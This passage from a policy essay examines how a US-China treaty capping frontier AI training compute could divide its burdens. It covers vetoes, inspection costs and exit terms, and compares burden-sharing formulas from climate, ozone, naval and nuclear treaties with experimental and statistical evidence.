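With only two members on the Executive Council, any decision would presumably need both to agree. This would give China the equal standing with the United States that a ratio would deny it, which might reduce R, the value China places on lost rank. A shared veto would not reduce the United States' computing power, so it may be the least burdensome concession available.

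But a veto also lets either member keep the existing rule in place. If the two members spent two years arguing over a lower cap, and methods improved at the rate Scher and colleagues use, training at the old cap could achieve what would have taken nine times as much compute when they began. A member that preferred a looser limit could get one by refusing to agree. The treaty could avoid this by lowering the cap automatically each year unless both members voted to keep it.

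If the United States and China both had to approve an end to the pause on frontier training, either could hold back the other's companies for as long as it liked. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as several years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. Each government would still judge whether those conditions were met, and the one that expected to win a restarted race would be quicker to say they were.

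Other states may also dislike a two-member council. Kanchwala notes that President Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. China would have to explain to developing countries why it had joined the United States in governing AI without them.

### Who bears the cost of inspection

The same inspection rules would cost the two countries different amounts. In the example, the United States has nine times as many chips as China, so inspectors would have nine times as many to count there. If each country paid a fee per chip, the United States would pay nine-tenths of the total.

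Inspection errors would also be unequal. If inspectors overlooked one chip in twenty in each country, they would miss 4.5 American units and 0.5 Chinese units. The overlooked American chips would amount to nearly half of China's stock, so China could reasonably ask for more thorough inspections in the United States than it accepted at home.

The United States could reply that secrets are easier to keep in China. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers and on interviews with researchers, and both work best where people can speak freely. They reject a system in which each country simply declares its chips, because each would assume the other was hiding some. Their proposal would let each government use its own intelligence services alongside the joint inspections.

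Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed reliable monitoring features for them. Scher and colleagues admit that this access could expose sensitive information. The leader has more valuable training methods to lose, and any leak would help the follower catch up. China might worry more about foreign inspectors near military or intelligence facilities. Amodei's evaluators would see even more of a company's methods, so a version of his plan that sent Chinese evaluators into American labs seems very unlikely.

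### Terms for leaving

Finke's July 2026 survey of exit terms suggests that an agreement to limit frontier AI should last five years and require four months' notice from a state that wants to leave. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

A fixed term makes an unequal agreement easier for China to sign if its computing power is growing, because it will be able to ask for better terms in five years. Second place then looks temporary, which Goldstein and Salib think China needs. The United States, however, might have to renegotiate from a weaker position. Opponents in both countries could also organise around the expiry date, as Japanese opponents of the naval limits did.

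A fixed cap would become less restrictive over a five-year term. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues use, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much after five years as about 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP does today, which is more than the threshold in California's law for frontier models. Without an effective ban on research, the cap would need to fall during the term.

The four months' notice would protect the United States better than China. If the United States gave notice while it had 70 idle units, it could use all of them as soon as the period ended, and China could not build anything comparable in four months. If China gave notice, the United States could prepare to restart and would still have far more chips. The leader would also have less time to respond as a pause went on. By Gan's figures, the follower would reach the frozen frontier 16 months after notice given early in a pause, but less than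 10 months after notice given two years later.

Negotiators could correct for this by requiring longer notice from the state with more idle chips. Finke chose a short notice period because of the risk from outsiders, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the next developer outside the two countries was about two years behind. If that is right, the United States and China could accept a longer period, at least in the first years of the agreement.

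## Which burden-sharing formulas last

A burden-sharing formula sets how much each party must give up. The table compares the treaty and AI cases, and lists Kyoto and Paris separately because they used opposite formulas.

| | Who is bound more | What compensates them | What leaving costs | Whether terms adjust | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised states | Tradable allowances, with a large surplus for Russia | Almost nothing | Fixed list of states, with targets renegotiated each period | Targets from 2008 to 2020, with fewer states in the second period |
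| Paris Agreement | Each state sets its own target | Finance, for developing states | Almost nothing | New plans every five years | Since 2016, though the United States has left twice |
| EU climate targets | Richer members | Spare allocations they can buy from poorer members | A place in the single market | New targets each period, based largely on income | Since 1998, and no member has left because of it |
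| Montreal Protocol | Rich states, which stop first and pay | Their own health gains and sales of substitutes | Trade in the chemicals | The parties can speed up the schedule by vote | Since 1987, and every UN member belongs |
| Naval treaties | Japan, France and Italy | For Japan, a ban on new bases in much of the Pacific | The other navies' restraint | Fixed ratios | 1922 to 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States without nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear technology and their neighbours' restraint | Possible sanctions or attack | Each nuclear-weapon state can block changes | Since 1970, with one announced withdrawal |
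| American chip limits | Countries outside the top group | More chips in return for security promises | For the United States, nothing | Whenever the American government chooses | Four months for the worldwide rule; since 2022 for China, with repeated changes |
| Laws on large AI developers | The largest developers | Very little | Access to the market | The EU can change its threshold quickly, American states less easily | Since 2025 |
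| US-China compute cap | Depends on the cap | Proposals include shared access to AI | A renewed race | Proposals include a fixed term | Not agreed |

The three arrangements that have held longest divide their burdens in very different ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the strongest states, the Montreal Protocol gives poorer states more time, and the European Union places the heaviest burden on its richest members. Most members of each would lose something they value by leaving. Yet Japan left the naval treaties even though that also meant giving up the limits on the other members' navies.

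### Why a formula can look better than it is

A useless burden-sharing formula can look successful because states choose which treaties to join, or because the problem being addressed is much cheaper to solve than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that negotiators sign one treaty on each of twenty problems, ten cheap to solve and ten expensive. A treaty has an 80 percent chance of lasting twenty years if its problem is cheap to solve and a 20 percent chance if it is expensive. Grace periods don't change these chances. But rich states concede them more readily when little is at stake, so eight of the treaties on cheap problems have them and only two of the treaties on expensive problems do. On average, 6.8 of the ten treaties with grace periods would last (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2), compared with 3.2 of the ten without. Grace periods would appear to double a treaty's chance of lasting, even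 though they have no effect on it.

The choice to join has a similar effect. If only states that expect an easy target accept a formula, their good record is weak evidence of whether the states that refused would have complied. Researchers have tried to reduce these problems by comparing many treaties and running experiments.

### Comparisons across many treaties

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, led a ten-year review of whether treaties achieve their aims. He describes, in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, a search of 24,096 records that found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their goals.

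For the other five fields, the review compared four design features: enforcement mechanisms, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were associated with greater effects.

This supports Barrett's emphasis on enforcement but offers little evidence about unequal burdens, because the review measured a treaty's effects, not how it divided the work or how long it lasted. The review may also miss successes, because once every state has joined a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol, no outsiders are left to compare with members. And states sometimes punish breaches informally, so a count of written penalties understates enforcement. For example, China faced pressure over CFC-11 although the other parties never used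 the protocol's penalties.

An AI agreement would need inspections as well as penalties, despite the weak result for transparency, because a penalty deters a secret breach only if someone is likely to detect the breach.

Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties had smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because consensus weakens the terms. Their review left out treaties between only two countries, so this finding may not mean that a deal between the United States and China would work better.

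They found larger effects in studies that measured change from signing than in studies that measured it from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. A less flattering explanation, based on Downs and colleagues' argument, is that governments sign when they already plan to change. Cuts in CFCs began before the Montreal Protocol required any, which fits this explanation well.

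Few studies directly test whether fair terms make an agreement last. The closest is *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, in which Druckman and Albin examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that were meant to end civil wars. They scored how central four principles (equality, proportionality, compensation and need) were to each text, and compared the total with how well the parties carried out the agreement over five years. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It fell to 0.46 after they controlled for how difficult each conflict was. Equality accounted for most of the relationship.

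That result depends heavily on two decisions. Druckman and Albin dropped Rwanda, where an agreement with a high justice score failed, because they judged that the president had signed under coercion. They also downgraded El Salvador, where an agreement with a fairly low score had counted as a success, because the promised social reforms never happened. Both decisions are defensible, but each strengthens the correlation, as Druckman and Albin acknowledge. Their published scores for all 16 cases, with El Salvador's original rating, give a correlation of about 0.40, or 0.22 after allowing for difficulty. With so few cases, a correlation of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

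Equality may also matter less outside civil wars. In *Justice and Negotiation*, Druckman and Wagner (2015) explain that equality in peace agreements meant treating former rebels as equal citizens. Their review finds that equality was relatively unimportant for effective trade agreements, and that talks between parties of nearly equal power are prone to deadlock because each side contests the other's claim to a larger share. The United States and China are close to equal in AI capability but far apart in compute, so each could choose the measure that supports its claim.

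Albin and Druckman's *Bargaining over Weapons* covers ten bilateral and ten multilateral negotiations on arms control, a subject closer to AI. The multilateral negotiations that divided benefits and burdens more fairly tended to produce more substantial agreements. In the bilateral ones, fair procedures, such as openness and giving each side a proper hearing, strongly affected how effective the negotiations were, though half of the cases accounted for most of this effect. Such procedures require much less sacrifice from the leader than giving up compute.

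But an effective negotiation may not produce a lasting treaty. In *Negotiating effectively*, a similar study of environmental talks, Albin and Druckman define effectiveness by how much the parties agreed on, how comprehensive the agreement was and how quickly they reached it. The Paris Agreement would do well on the number of parties that agreed, although the United States has left it twice.

Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, studied durability using a little over 40 arms control negotiations from 1945 to 2010. Nelson found that the small, short agreements usually recommended to reduce risk are easier to reach but less durable, and that agreements last longer when they cover a wide range of terms and include confidence-building measures. For example, the intrusive measures in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe helped it survive large political and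 technological changes for years, though some members eventually withdrew.

Selection is a problem here too, since governments that trust each other more may write broader treaties and also keep them longer. Nelson's finding still fits the naval record, in which countries competed in cruisers after they agreed to limit battleships. The finding counts somewhat against an AI agreement that caps only training compute.

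### Experiments with unequal players

In an experiment, researchers assign the larger burden at random, so participants cannot choose an easy position. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students in Germany play a game in groups of six (*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, 2011). Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, the group had a 50 percent chance of losing all of that money.

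A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and were left with €28, while the other three paid nothing and still had €40. All groups therefore began the remaining seven rounds with €36 in the account and €84 still to raise.

If everyone in an unequal group paid €2 a round from then on, the rich players would finish with €26 each and the poor with €14. The poor would have no reason to cooperate, because they could expect €14 anyway by paying nothing and taking a 50 percent risk of losing their €28. If the rich paid €20 each and the poor €8, everyone would finish with €20, but the rich would do no better than by gambling. A split in between would leave both better off than gambling. For example, if the rich paid €18 and the poor €10, they would finish with €22 and €18.

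Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. In other groups, players could twice make nonbinding pledges about how much they would pay. Seven of the ten equal groups and six of the ten unequal groups that could make pledges reached the target.

With only ten groups of each kind, the evidence that inequality itself does harm is weak. Even if inequality had no effect, the equal groups would do better by at least this much about one time in six. The payments within the unequal groups are more informative. In successful groups, rich and poor players paid about the same over the whole game, roughly €20 each. In failing groups, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also paid more in the first free round, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups.

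Players judged fairness partly by their own interests. Ninety percent of poor players agreed that the rich should pay more, compared with 62 percent of rich players.

The experiment gives some support to early, visible concessions on AI by the party with the most left to give. But it leaves out rivalry. A player who finished with €26 could not use the money to threaten one who finished with €14, so R, the value of rank in the condition for staying in an agreement, was close to zero. Every payment was also public, and not every training run would be.

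History can also influence how parties split a burden. *Information about historical emissions drives the division of climate change mitigation costs* describes a game in which one generation of players creates wealth and emissions, and the next inherits the wealth and negotiates over the cost of cleaning up. Telling the second generation where its wealth came from changed how it divided the cost. This finding may be harder to apply to AI, because China cannot point to past American training runs that did as much damage as a century of emissions.

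Governments also need support at home. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Each person saw four pairs of hypothetical climate agreements with randomly chosen terms and picked one from each pair. The least popular way to divide the cost was for only rich countries to pay. People were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement if it divided the cost in proportion to current emissions.

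Dividing the cost by past emissions was about as popular as having rich countries pay more than poor ones, although developed countries caused nearly all past emissions and would have paid almost the whole cost. People in these four rich countries seem to have accepted paying a much larger share as long as everyone contributed something. The survey didn't cover developing countries, where the answers might be quite different.

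The total cost mattered more than how countries split it. Raising the cost to households from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP reduced support by 10 points, and raising it to 2 percent reduced it by about 25. Increasing the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 raised support by 9 points in this early version of the study. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013) reports an increase of about 15 points in the published version.

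A small sanction for missing a target slightly increased support in the pooled results, though not in Britain or the United States, and a large one reduced it by 5 points. So the enforcement that seems to make treaties effective may also reduce voters' support for them.

### Equal percentage cuts

An equal percentage cut would preserve the United States' relative lead over China, even though it seems neutral. In the example where the United States has 90 units of AI compute and China has 10, the United States would still have nine times as much after any cut short of 100 percent.

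The Montreal Protocol set equal percentage cuts for developed states, and those limits held. But they soon led to a complete ban, under which no state kept an advantage in CFCs, and the United States would have gained even from cutting its emissions alone. The protocol is therefore poor evidence that equal percentage cuts would last between two rivals if the cuts were only partial. The European Commission rejected equal percentage cuts as too hard on poor members.

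The formula therefore looks more promising for a near-total ban on large AI training runs than for a partial cut in total AI compute. Even under a ban, the United States would keep its advantage in running existing models.

### Fixed ratios

The naval treaties are the only case here of rivals accepting an openly unequal ratio. They held for more than thirteen years, which is respectable. Japan's invasion of Manchuria probably did as much as the ratio to end them, but we can't separate the two effects using a single case.

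An equal ratio has not clearly done better. New START gave the United States and Russia the same limit on deployed warheads and lasted from 2011 to 2026, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both treaties weakened as relations between the parties worsened, and each had an expiry date or an earliest withdrawal date.

A ratio also reflects the balance of power on the day the parties sign. Warships took years to build, so the naval balance changed fairly slowly. If China's compute doubled every year while American compute stood still, today's ratio of 9:1 would fall to 4.5:1 in a year and to about 1:1 in just over three years. China would have a strong reason to refuse a ratio based on today's stocks, or to leave soon after accepting it. A fixed ratio might work for a year or two, but the parties would be renegotiating almost constantly.

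### Permanent exemptions

The Kyoto Protocol gave poorer states an open-ended exemption from emissions limits, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five strongest nuclear powers from giving up their weapons. The nuclear exemption has lasted much longer, even though it looks less fair.

*Justice in Negotiation*, an essay on bargaining, offers a partial explanation. It argues that parties accept unequal divisions when they get something in exchange, perhaps at another time, and that otherwise talks reach a stalemate. Most states without nuclear weapons get their neighbours' restraint in return for their own, whereas Kyoto's industrialised members got no restraint from the exempt states, whose emissions were growing fastest.

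The survey result also counts against exemptions, but 5 to 7 points of public support would not have changed the Senate's vote of 95 to 0. Domestic politics and the exemption both worked against American ratification of Kyoto, so we can't tell from that case how much the exemption did by itself. And the superpowers coerced some states into staying non-nuclear, so those states' compliance is hardly evidence that they found the division acceptable.

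If an AI agreement exempted the follower, the leader would get almost nothing in return for complying. If it exempted the leader, the follower would have to accept permanent second place. Neither version suits the United States and China. Exempting states with no prospect of building frontier models would do little harm, as long as developers could not move their training runs there.

### Grace periods

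Grace periods have the best record of the formulas that treat parties unequally. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing states had extra years to meet the same final duty as other parties, and they met it. Druckman and Albin cite the protocol as a case in which several principles of fairness worked together, with unequal early duties leading to equal ones later. Bechtel and Scheve's respondents also preferred rules under which everyone contributes.

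It is hard to tell how much the Montreal Protocol's grace periods contributed to compliance, because the protocol combined them with funding and the threat of trade restrictions, and cheap substitutes arrived during the delay. Countries that started late could buy the technology that others had developed. The Kigali Amendment uses the same method with four groups of countries, but most developing states have not yet reached a demanding limit.

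Grace periods are hard to time under a compute cap. In the earlier example, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per run does not affect the follower for two years. A grace period shorter than that would not help the follower, and a longer one would let it overtake the leader. Under a much lower cap that stops both states at once, even a short grace period would let the follower keep advancing while the leader could not. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing states did not create this problem, because a state that kept using CFCs gained no military advantage over the United States.

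Extra time would be safer for duties that don't directly affect the race, such as setting up a licensing agency or registering older chips. Poorer states with few chips could have several years to meet these duties.

### Graduation by a measured index

The European Union's emissions targets come closest to graduation, since they tighten as a member country's income rises relative to that of other members. Ireland stayed in the system even when this rule gave it one of the strictest targets. Japan, by contrast, refused a second round of targets under the Kyoto Protocol, partly because the protocol had no such rule.

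That favours graduation, but only the European Union has seriously tried it, and its members would lose access to the single market if they left. It is also not yet clear whether members will pay large bills when the formula requires it.

The index needs to be hard to manipulate. No government would shrink its economy to get an easier climate target, but a government might well hide chips if its limit depended on how many it declared. A formula that jumps at a threshold increases the incentive to cheat, because a state just below the threshold gains a lot by staying there. The European Union avoids large jumps by placing targets on straight lines between countries.

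An AI agreement could also use a formula that raises a state's burden as its compute grows. Suppose a state with 10 units of compute switches off nothing, a state with 90 switches off 40 percent, and the percentage rises in a straight line between them. If the United States had 90 units and China had 10, the United States could use 54 and China all 10. If China then grew to 50 units, it would have to switch off 20 percent and could use 40. The United States would know in advance that China's burden would grow with its compute, and China could still narrow the gap. But the American government would have to accept the narrower gap, and both governments would have to trust the count of each state's compute.

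### Thresholds

A threshold spares small parties the burden of rules meant for large ones. The laws on AI developers rely on thresholds, and the Montreal Protocol used one to give extra time only to developing states with low consumption of ozone-depleting substances per head. That threshold worked for decades because it determined which states got extra time before a common deadline, and the deadline stayed fixed when a state's consumption changed.

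Compute thresholds have a much shorter record, and the duties attached to them are light, so continued support from the largest developers is weak evidence that they will last. Training runs and methods also change fast enough to make any fixed threshold obsolete within a few years. A threshold that an agency can update, combined with a test of company size, seems likely to last longer, but no AI law has been in force long enough to confirm this.

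In a treaty, a threshold would be more useful for deciding which countries need inspectors than for dividing the burden between the United States and China, because both would be far above any sensible threshold.

### Self-chosen targets

The Paris Agreement shows that nearly every state will join if it can set its own target, but that the targets will then add up to too little. Experiments suggest that pledges might do better when the group is dividing a known total and falling short could bring a sudden, shared loss. In the game run by Tavoni and colleagues, everyone could lose their money if the group fell short by a single euro, and players mostly did what they had announced. Paris has a temperature goal, but missing it slightly brings no such loss.

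Another climate experiment had a less encouraging result. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2024) tested pledges, financial penalties and peer evaluation, separately and together, and found that the agreements did not reduce emissions. Poirier and Hoffman similarly found that transparency and oversight were not associated with greater effects.

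The Paris Agreement's record is hard to interpret because governments tend to promise what they already expect to do. The same is true of AI companies' voluntary commitments, several of which allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival does. Self-chosen targets could still help divide a total the parties had already agreed on. For example, if the United States and China agreed to use no more than 60 units of compute between them, each could propose a split before they bargained. Without an agreed total, each would choose a limit that required little sacrifice.

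### Side payments

The evidence for side payments is solid where the recipient is poor and the payment covers a measurable cost. The Multilateral Fund paid for particular factories and released money after checking results. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, groups succeeded when their rich members paid part of the poor members' share.

The effect of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is hard to separate from that of the protocol's trade bans, and Taiwan complied without being paid. Payments can also weaken an agreement, so their form matters at least as much as their size. Russia's surplus allowances helped bring the Kyoto Protocol into force, but they let other states meet their targets while cutting their emissions less. India used a civilian reactor supplied by Canada to produce plutonium for a bomb.

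Payments must also continue when governments change. Bechtel and Scheve found that support falls steadily as household costs rise, so an opposition party would have an obvious reason to attack large transfers to a rival. In November 2026, donors approved much less for the Multilateral Fund than its experts had recommended, even though the protocol has an excellent record.

China could afford to refuse money, and the United States already has most of what China could offer it. Payments are therefore a more plausible way to bring in other states than to settle how the two leading states share the burden.
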